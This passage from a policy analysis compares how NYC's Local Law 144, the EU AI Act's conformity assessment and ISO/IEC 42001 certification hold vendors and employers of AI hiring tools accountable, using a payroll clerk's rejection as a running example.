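For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

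The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have used it in ways the law does not cover. The notices are even harder to count, because an employer can send them to candidates by post or email. Nobody publishes a list of the employers that need an audit, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or hiding something.

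The 18 published audits are probably not typical either. A company that publishes a poor ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as saying that lawyers may therefore advise clients that "non-compliance with LL 144 is less risky". If companies follow that advice, the public sees mostly the good results.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. They blamed its failure to define key terms clearly, and the auditors they interviewed also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Comments on the draft rules help explain this difficulty. Employers may record applicants' sex and ethnicity but often do not share them with the vendor, which holds the scores. Many vendors avoid collecting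 demographic data, partly because privacy laws direct companies to keep as little data as possible. An auditor needs both the scores and the demographic data, and the city does not allow the use of software to infer missing demographic details. Where there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards.

Both studies cover the law's first year, when everyone involved was still learning the rules, so they are better evidence of a weak start than of how many employers comply now.

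### Employers decide whether the law applies

The largest gap is in the definition of a covered tool. The council's text covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

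An employer that weighs a software score at 34%, experience at 33% and education at 33% needs an audit. If it moves one point from the score to experience, it no longer needs one, though almost every candidate would get the same result. The weights are internal, and many recruiters never write any down.

The clerk's employer ought to be covered, because the score alone determined whether anyone read her application. But the employer could say that the software suggests an order and a recruiter makes every decision, and the vendor's terms may already describe the process this way. An employer that concludes it is not covered does not have to file that conclusion, explain it or get anyone to agree. Having a recruiter take the blame for a rejection therefore also gives the employer a reason to skip the audit.

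The council sensibly excluded spreadsheets and junk-mail filters from its definition, and some employers do treat a score as minor. But each employer decides in private whether its own use of a score is minor, and it has the most to lose from an audit. A Canadian department that underestimates a system's impact at least has to publish its answers.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

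The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. City staff had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and they did not consult the city's technology office, though they could have.

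Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations were real. Still, the 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The department was therefore checking the companies that had made the most visible effort to comply, and it had not looked for those that had published nothing.

The city department that enforces the law mainly waited for complaints, and very few arrived, Timko and Schmidt report. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of those calls, so they never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

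Better call handling would solve only part of this. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and a description of any notice they received. A candidate whose employer ignored the law has received no notice and may not know that software was involved, so they may have little to report.

The department replied that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, which is fair. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defense because it had little evidence of any kind. Most complaints were misdirected, and the department had examined few companies.

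The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer review of audits and more use of outside technical help. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The main weakness therefore remains, because an employer that neither publishes an audit nor tells applicants about the software is still unlikely to be caught.

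### New leadership in 2026

The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He took over in early 2026, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. A new Research and Analytics Division should help the department investigate companies' data, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. His staff must divide their time between those tools and personalised pricing, subscriptions and hidden fees.

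The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. This could matter more for Local Law 144 than a new rule, because the department already has the authority to look for violations without a complaint.

The rules appear to have changed little. In August 2026 the city's web page on the law, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to one rule and the 2023 guide. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could supply better evidence for an amendment, but the law gives rejected candidates nothing new.

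### The case for the law, and how to repair it

Local Law 144 improves on most AI documentation in one respect, because auditors have to use a fixed formula and report every sizeable group, whereas the writer of a model card chooses which tests to report. Publication also worked when employers complied, since the Comptroller's staff could read the audits that 32 companies had published and find problems that the city had missed.

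Supporters can also defend the decision not to penalise a low ratio. Because the four-fifths benchmark is erratic, an automatic ban would remove some decent tools and leave some bad ones. It might also push employers back to unaided human screening, which can be just as biased and which nobody audits. On this view, penalties should come from discrimination law, with the audits as evidence. That would be a good arrangement if employers had to produce the evidence, but at present they can avoid doing so by deciding that they are exempt.

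An amended law could start by presuming that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, and require any employer that disagrees to file a short explanation with the city, signed by a named manager. Employers would also file their audits with the city. A missing filing would then show that an employer either doesn't use such software or has broken the law, and a false explanation would itself be a violation.

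Recent laws in other states include some of what New York's law lacks. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027. It applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer could not avoid the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight than experience. Employers will have to tell candidates the tool's trade name, which New York asks for in a complaint. Courts hearing discrimination claims can also consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives companies a reason to test, whereas New York's law gives them a reason to hide the result. But Connecticut does not require an audit, so an employer with a bad tool can choose not to test it.

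Illinois addressed the problem more directly. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. New York could keep its audit and add a milder consequence, such as requiring a written explanation and a second test, separated by type of job, whenever a ratio falls below 0.80. The audit should also cover age, which the clerk's employer can currently leave out.

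Vendors would need duties of their own. They hold the scores and supply many employers at once, so requiring them by law to give auditors those scores would remove much of the difficulty with data. The department could also ask each large vendor for a list of its New York clients and compare it with the audits those clients have published. That would identify employers that have published no audit, without waiting for a complaint, and the commissioner can already issue subpoenas.

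## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

For hiring software, the EU's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on the company that sells it, the provider, and lets that company check its own work. In this check, called a conformity assessment, the provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it in the EU. New York instead places every duty on the employer and requires an outsider to test the software.

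Conformity assessment comes from product safety law. For decades the EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices by setting broad requirements in law and leaving the detail to technical standards. The manufacturer declares that its product complies and attaches the CE mark. For some riskier products, a certifier must agree first. The AI Act applies this method to software that can harm people's rights as well as their health. Sellers of hiring software do not have to comply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed their duties in July 2026.

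### Deciding whether the tool is high-risk

If the vendor in the payroll clerk's case wants to sell its screening tool in Germany, it first has to work out whether the tool is high-risk, because only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is high-risk if it affects safety and the product already needs an outside check. AI is also high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, across eight areas.

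A system on the list can still avoid being classified as high-risk if it has no material influence on a decision. In the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, software that schedules interviews or confirms that an applicant belongs to the bar is not high-risk. A tool that compares applicants with past hires and ranks them for a recruiter is high-risk, even if the recruiter can overrule it.

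This closes much of the gap that lets New York employers avoid an audit by adjusting the score's weight. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. The vendor therefore cannot change the classification by writing into its terms that the recruiter makes every decision.

A vendor that thinks its tool is exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements must write down its reasons before selling the tool and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see those reasons. In 2026 the EU shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, whereas New York's law does not require registration.

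### The risks, the data and the technical file

Article 9 of the Act requires the vendor to manage risks for as long as the tool is on the market. The vendor must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the tool's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must estimate how serious these risks are, reduce them, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. If customer reports reveal new risks, the vendor must handle them in the same way.

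One risk of the clerk's tool is that it ranks older applicants too low because so few appear in the training data. A foreseeable misuse is that recruiters reject everyone below the cut-off without reading the applications. The developer could declare this misuse out of scope in the model card, but Article 9 requires the vendor to first reduce the risk through the design, as far as is technically feasible. The vendor could do so here by removing the default cut-off.

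The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the vendor must examine it for bias. The EU lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, and in 2026 it extended this permission to deployers. Under the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, a company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and it may not pass the data to anyone else. An employer may therefore be unable to share its ethnicity records with the vendor that holds the scores. New York's auditors met much the same obstacle.

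Age is not sensitive data in this sense, so ordinary privacy rules apply to it. The vendor would face no special legal obstacle to running the test the clerk needed.

The vendor records all this in a technical file, whose contents Annex IV of the Act prescribes.

| Part of the file | What the vendor would record for the screening tool |
|---|---|
| General description | Its purpose and version, how it fits into an employer's systems, instructions for use |
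| Development | Why the designers chose this model, what it optimises for, where the training data came from |
| Testing | Measures used, possible discriminatory effects, test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
| Performance and limits | Accuracy for particular groups, unintended results that the vendor can foresee |
| Risk management | The risks and what the vendor did about them |
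| Changes | What the vendor altered over the tool's life |
| Standards | Which standards the vendor followed, or how else it met the requirements |
| Monitoring | How the vendor will follow the tool's performance after sale |

The signatures are an improvement on a model card because, if nobody compared scores by age, an investigator can see whose report should have included the comparison. The vendor must keep the file for ten years after the tool goes on the market, which is long enough for most disputes. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler form.

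The clerk cannot read the file, because it goes only to authorities and to the certifier, if there is one. But an equality body investigating her complaint could probably get it. Under the 2026 amendments, a public body that enforces discrimination law can ask the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products already on sale) for documents it needs. If the regulator does not have them, it must request them from the vendor or the employer.

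### A quality system with names in it

Besides the technical file, which describes the tool, the vendor needs a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that describe how the company works. *Article 17* of the Act lists 13 elements of this system, including design control, testing, data management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. The 13th is "an accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for the other 12.

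This framework is the Act's most direct answer to the problem of many hands inside a company. The vendor must decide, before anything goes wrong, who is responsible for the training data and who for the tests. The Act does not specify how senior these people must be, so a vendor could give the whole framework to a junior compliance officer. Canada's directive, by contrast, normally makes a senior civil servant responsible. The framework only has to be proportionate to the size of the company, which is fair to a six-person start-up but leaves a lot to judgement.

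### The vendor checks its own work

The route for hiring tools is called internal control. It has few steps:

1. The vendor confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17. It compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match the file, as Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out.
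2. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which gives the name and position of the person who signed. The declaration states that the vendor alone is responsible for it.
3. It attaches the CE mark, which can be digital for software.
4. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database, most of which is public.
5. After the sale, it collects information on how the tool performs and corrects or withdraws it if it no longer complies.

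No outsider has to see the file before the tool goes on sale. If a certifier took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the CE mark, so a customer who sees no number can tell that the vendor assessed itself.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the vendor planned and described in the original file do not count as substantial, even if the tool keeps learning from new data. This rule is sensible because reassessing a system after every monthly update would be unworkable, but it means the tool that ranks the clerk could behave quite differently from the version the vendor assessed.

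Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) object in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control involves a single assessment of the quality management system, and nobody outside the company returns to check whether staff follow it. They consider one assessment inconclusive for software that learns or that nobody can fully explain, because so much depends on how the company handles changes. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves certifiers and so has some interest in more certification, though they write in a personal capacity. Their argument still holds for a hiring tool that learns from each year's recruits, since it may also learn the biases in each year's hiring decisions.

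Lawmakers chose internal control because product certifiers understood lifts and pacemakers but knew little about discrimination. The Act therefore limits certifiers' role at first, though the Commission can later require certifiers to assess the other listed uses. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough certifiers. It may struggle to judge how well internal control works, since most of the evidence will be in files that the vendors wrote.

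After the sale, a market surveillance authority can demand the file, test the tool and order the vendor to withdraw it. Fines for breaking most of these rules go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. If the vendor had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office would supervise it instead, with powers to enter offices and copy records. But someone has to suspect a problem before any of these powers are used. Jacobs and colleagues also note that the CE mark, which signals declared conformity, does not protect the vendor from product liability.

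### When a certifier has to agree

A notified body is an organisation designated by an EU member state to carry out third-party conformity assessments. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out when a provider must use one.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider follows harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
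| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider follows only part of them | A notified body |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and elections | The provider |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Providers therefore need no outside approval in seven of the Act's eight listed areas. An algorithm that helps decide whether someone gets asylum, a loan or a university place goes through the same internal control as the clerk's screening tool. Biometrics is the exception, though a public authority takes the notified body's place if the customer is a police force or an immigration service. Face recognition for police body cameras, which Axon's board opposed, would come under that rule in the EU.

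A provider of biometric software may assess itself only if there are standards for it to follow. This is a sound rule, because when nobody has agreed on what a good test looks like, someone independent should check the provider's test. The same reasoning applies to hiring software, so it is odd that under Article 43 hiring vendors assess themselves, through internal control, whether or not standards exist.

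A notified body does much more than a New York bias auditor. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it assesses both the quality management system and the technical file. It can see the training and test data where relevant, demand more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can access the trained model only after every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

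After approval, the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment. The notified body also audits the provider periodically and may retest the system. The provider chooses its own notified body, usually a private company that charges for its work. To stop providers from applying to several at once, Annex VII requires them to declare in writing that they have not lodged the same application with another notified body.

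In 2026, lawmakers closed a gap in the Act's rules for AI in products. The original Act did not always require a check of how the manufacturer worked. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added that check but dropped the rules on examining the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some certifiers could then approve a company without testing its AI. The final version requires both the check on the manufacturer and an examination of the file. Jacobs and colleagues also identified a gap for custom-made medical devices. Most of these need no outside check under medical device law, so AI in them does not count as high-risk, however serious the consequences of a fault.

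### When the employer becomes a provider

The employer in the clerk's case is the deployer, and its duties are lighter. It must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool's performance, tell the vendor about risks and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects an applicant on the basis of the ranking, she can ask it to explain the tool's role in the decision. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a tool, but most private employers need not.

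The employer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This could protect the recruiter from being blamed for the tool's mistakes, because the employer is now responsible for the failure if it gave her no training and no power to overrule the tool.

A deployer can also turn into a provider and take on the whole set of duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this happens:

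- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that raises the cut-off from 60 to 70 within the vendor's settings would normally remain a deployer. An employer that retrains the model on its own staff records has probably made a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for the retraining. A change of purpose is the easiest change to overlook. If a human resources manager asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank 200 CVs, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to prepare a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity.

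The chatbot's developer would then cease to be the provider for that use, but would have to help the employer. The 2026 amendments specify that this help means providing enough documentation to assess compliance, a list of known limitations, and access for testing, and they make a refusal punishable by a fine. But the developer has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use included one sentence saying so, the employer would have all the provider's duties and no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them.

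That outcome is defensible if the employer ignored a clear warning, because a developer cannot prepare files for every use its customers invent. It is less fair if developers put the sentence in every contract while advertising their chatbots to human resources departments.

Companies further back in the supply chain have duties too. The clerk's vendor did not build the scoring model, so it must have a written agreement with the model developer on the information and access the vendor needs to comply. Article 25 extends this requirement to suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but does not mention data. It is therefore unclear whether the firm that sold the records of past hires must help, and the vendor will be responsible for data whose origins it may not know. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains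 are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

### Late standards and the 2026 delay

The Act is deliberately vague. For instance, it calls for "sufficiently representative" data without stating how many applicants over fifty would be enough. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are meant to supply such detail. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply.

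In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, when its citation in the Official Journal took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The other standards were still in development that month.

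EN 18286 helps a vendor organise itself. It leaves risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity to other standards, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains. A vendor that follows the standard can presume that its management system complies with Article 17, but cannot presume that its tool complies. The new standard also does not let biometric providers assess themselves, because they would need standards for the system itself.

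People outside the standards organisations also find it hard to follow their work. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because a standard on bias would effectively set how much inequality in a hiring tool is acceptable.

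By the time the quality standard appeared, the EU had postponed the rules. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council of member states approved it on 29 June. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules were originally due to apply.

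| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay was needed because standards and official guidance were late, as were the national authorities that enforce the Act and the arrangements for designating notified bodies. Without the delay, companies would have faced higher costs than lawmakers expected, and each country might have interpreted the requirements differently. A biometric provider could have been legally required to use a notified body when none was ready to take the work. To ease a similar shortage for products such as medical devices, the amendments let existing certifiers of those products assess the AI in them, provided that they have the right expertise and apply for designation under the AI Act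 by 28 January 2028.

These reasons are weaker for hiring tools, because their vendors need no notified body and harmonised standards are voluntary. Article 17 requires providers to describe how they will comply where standards do not cover a requirement. A vendor could have examined its training data for age bias in August 2026 without waiting for a committee to finish the standards. The delay saves the vendor some duplicated work but leaves people like the clerk without the protection for 16 more months.

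Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the delay from the opposite side, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. She is right that the main requirements for a hiring vendor are almost the same as before. A company that found them unworkable in 2026 will probably still do so in 2027, though it should have more guidance by then.

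The delay also makes an older exemption more valuable. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendments clarify that selling one unit before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. If the vendor sells the first copy of its screening tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the unchanged tool for years without a technical file, a declaration or a CE mark. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' tools have no such deadline.

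This gives the vendor a reason to finish a version quickly and then avoid changing it. If the vendor discovers in 2028 that the tool ranks older applicants too low, and fixing this requires a redesign, the redesign will bring the tool under the full rules. The vendor might reasonably worry more about the paperwork than about a complaint. Discrimination law would still apply, but the clerk would have to sue without the records the Act was supposed to produce.

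### The certified breast implants

Even when a notified body takes part, a dishonest provider may deceive it. The best-known example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system, and the resulting approval allowed it to sell implants with the CE mark. PIP then filled many of them with a cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By common estimates, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

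TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the truth from the certifier. In 2013 a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud. PIP was bankrupt by then, so women who wanted compensation turned to TÜV Rheinland.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 and argued that if TÜV Rheinland had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have seen that the company was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required a notified body to do.

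The court answered in February 2017, in *Schmitt* (C-219/15). It held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court accepted that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

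French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021, the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case brought by about 2,700 women. The company had always maintained that PIP deceived it too. That was true, but a certifier that only has to detect honest mistakes does little to protect patients from dishonest manufacturers, where they need protection most.

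*Schmitt* concerned medical devices and a directive that the EU has since replaced, so it does not directly bind courts on AI. They may well reason similarly, because the AI Act uses the same system of notified bodies. An AI certifier would then be safest acting on warning signs, and it will have more of them than TÜV Rheinland did, because researchers publish tests of AI products, customers complain online, and providers must report serious incidents. A notified body that kept renewing a certificate after several studies had found the same bias would have trouble claiming it had no evidence.

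Just as PIP used the wrong silicone, an AI provider could submit a carefully trained model for assessment and sell a cheaper one, or change the model a week after the audit. Reading the file or testing the copy that the provider supplied would not reveal this. The certifier would have to get the product the way a customer does, run the same tests on it and compare the results with those in the file. It could also check computing bills and training records, the equivalent of PIP's invoices. Annex VII lets a notified body ask for all necessary information and run extra tests during its audits, but does not require the extra tests.

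After the PIP scandal, the EU required certifiers of many medical devices to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act's procedure provides for periodic audits and access to the provider's premises but does not require unannounced visits. Its drafters may have thought such visits less useful for software, since a provider can switch models in seconds. The speed of switching is a good argument for unannounced tests of the product on sale, which the procedure does not require either.

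Notified bodies have more to lose under the AI Act, which requires them to carry liability insurance and lets authorities fine them for breaking its rules on independence and assessment procedure. Fines do not compensate victims, though, and whether a victim can claim from a certifier still depends on the country where she sues. After PIP went bankrupt, the German and French patients could at least pursue its certifier, which was solvent. Internal control involves no certifier, so if the clerk's vendor went bankrupt, she could seek compensation only from the employer and perhaps the model developer.

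## ISO/IEC 42001 certification

The EU's AI Act does not require the vendor of the payroll clerk's screening tool to hire a certifier, but the vendor can still hire one to reassure employers who cannot inspect the tool. The main international standard for such certification is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023.

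ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate covers only the management system, within a stated scope, and does not mean that any model is safe, accurate or fair.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls, such as documentation and governance, from tests of how a system behaves. It lists seven ways to check human oversight, all of them controls, and seven ways to check technical robustness, five of them tests. One of the oversight checks, taken from ISO/IEC 42001, is whether an organisation has defined and documented who oversees its AI. An auditor could check this without running the AI.

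In the clerk's case, the auditor would ask whether the vendor has a procedure for finding bias, who runs it and where the results are. A good auditor might notice that the procedure covers sex but not age. The auditor would not have to compare the scores of older and younger applicants.

### From scope to renewal

The vendor would go through these steps:

1. **Scope.** It decides which activities, products and sites the management system covers.
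2. **Risk assessment.** It identifies what could go wrong, how likely that is and how serious it would be, such as a lawsuit over age bias.
3. **Impact assessment.** It considers the effects on people outside the company, such as older applicants whose applications nobody reads. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on this.
4. **Controls.** It chooses measures to deal with the risks. The standard's Annex A lists 38 to consider, on subjects such as data quality, staff roles and suppliers.
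5. **Statement of applicability.** It lists its controls and gives its reasons for including or leaving out each one in the annex.
6. **Internal audit.** It checks its own work, and senior managers review the results.
7. **Stage 1 audit.** The certifier examines the documents and decides whether the vendor is ready for a full audit.
8. **Stage 2 audit.** The certifier's auditors interview staff and look at a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. The vendor must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate.
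9. **Surveillance and renewal.** The auditors return at least once a year for a smaller audit. The certificate lasts three years, and the vendor needs a fuller audit to renew it.

The separate impact assessment is one of the standard's better features. Rejected applicants seldom find out why they were rejected, so age bias might do them a lot of harm while posing little risk to the vendor's business. A company that assessed only its own risks could reasonably give the problem low priority.

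But the vendor has a lot of freedom in the first five steps. It could certify the team that builds its payroll software and leave out the hiring tool. The standard also sets no limit on bias, so the vendor could measure a gap between age groups, decide to tolerate it and still pass. It would at least have to record that decision and who made it, which helps with the problem of many hands.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the advantage of yearly audit visits, which internal control under the AI Act does not require. However, it does not give a company the presumption of compliance with the Act that the European quality-management standard would.

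### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but does not certify organizations against them. Separate companies do the certifying, and an accreditation body checks whether they are competent and impartial by examining their procedures and watching some of their audits. The accreditation body can suspend a certifier's accreditation. A certifier cannot design a client's management system and then certify it.

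ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. It covers their competence, independence and audit process, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*. The aim is for a certificate to mean the same thing whichever accredited certifier issues it. Rules on competence are needed because auditors who have spent their careers on data security may not know how a model picks up bias from old hiring records.

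The chain of certification and accreditation has two weaknesses. A certifier can usually operate without accreditation and sell certificates that look much like accredited ones, so the buyer has to check whether the certifier is accredited. The company also pays the certifier, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body, so each depends to some extent on the organisations it checks.

### Anthropic's certificate

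Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier AI laboratories to get one. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry also lists the certificate (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

| Detail | Anthropic's announcement | Registry listing |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Schellman Compliance | Not given |
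| Accreditation body | ANSI National Accreditation Board | Not given |
| Date | Announced 13 January 2025 | Listed 21 October 2025 |
| Scope | "our AI management system" | Not given |
| Expiry date | Not given | Not given |

The announcement names every organization in the certification chain, so a buyer can confirm that the certifier is accredited. It gives much less detail about what Schellman examined. Anthropic refers readers to its online Trust Center for the certificate, and a buyer would have to look there for the exact scope.

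The certificate's scope matters because Anthropic sells to businesses and also runs a chatbot for the public. Its help page *What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?* lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers readers elsewhere for consumer products. The page does not establish whether the certificate covers the consumer chatbot.

If the certificate follows the usual three-year cycle, it will run until about January 2028. Anthropic has released several generations of models since Schellman's audit, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the audit could not have covered these models. Schellman's yearly visits should still show whether Anthropic followed its own procedures in building them. The certificate also predates the final version of ISO/IEC 42006.

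Anthropic's central claim, that the certificate provides "independent validation" that it has implemented a framework for dealing with risks, is reasonable. It is less justified in offering the certificate to the public as assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety", because a company can follow a risk procedure carefully and still decide to accept a large risk. Anthropic's system cards are more useful for understanding that decision because they rate the remaining risk.

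The registry listed the certificate nine months after the announcement, so counting registry entries would be a poor way to measure how many companies have one.

### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

The economic case for certification is that buyers cannot see how carefully a vendor works. Suppose an employer would pay $60,000 a year for a hiring tool from a careful vendor and $40,000 for one from a careless vendor. Half of all vendors are careful, but the employer cannot tell which, so it offers everyone $50,000. Careful vendors then earn no more than careless ones, and some will stop being careful.

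Suppose a certificate costs a careful vendor $5,000 a year, because it mostly has to document what it already does. A careless vendor would have to spend $25,000 to change its practices. The certificate raises the price a vendor can charge from $40,000 to $60,000, so only careful vendors find it worthwhile. The employer can then tell careful vendors from careless ones without inspecting them.

The certificate distinguishes careful vendors from careless ones only if it costs careless vendors more to get. If someone sells convincing ready-made evidence for $5,000, careless vendors will get certificates too. The price employers offer then returns to $50,000, and every vendor is $5,000 worse off. No vendor can safely drop the certificate, because employers would assume that a vendor without one was careless and offer it $40,000.

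Buyers can also read too much into a genuine certificate. ServiceNow, a business software company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, tells customers that using "certified AI services" can demonstrate their commitment to responsibly developed technology. A footnote correctly states that the certificate covers only the company's AI management system, but a customer who reads only the main text could easily think an auditor had approved the product.

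An unofficial guide, Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, gives sensible advice about a similar certificate for information security. Buyers should check that the certifier is accredited, that the scope includes the service they use, and that the certificate is current, and they should ask for the statement of applicability. A buyer could do all of this in an afternoon, and the statement would show whether the vendor had left out any controls on data.

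Sridhar wants more from a certification scheme, including a public complaint process and the authority to refer companies to regulators. She directs privacy initiatives at BBB National Programs, an American organisation that runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in promoting them. But both suggestions would help someone like the clerk, who is not the certifier's customer and has no contract with anyone in the chain.

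### Who pays the auditor

A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

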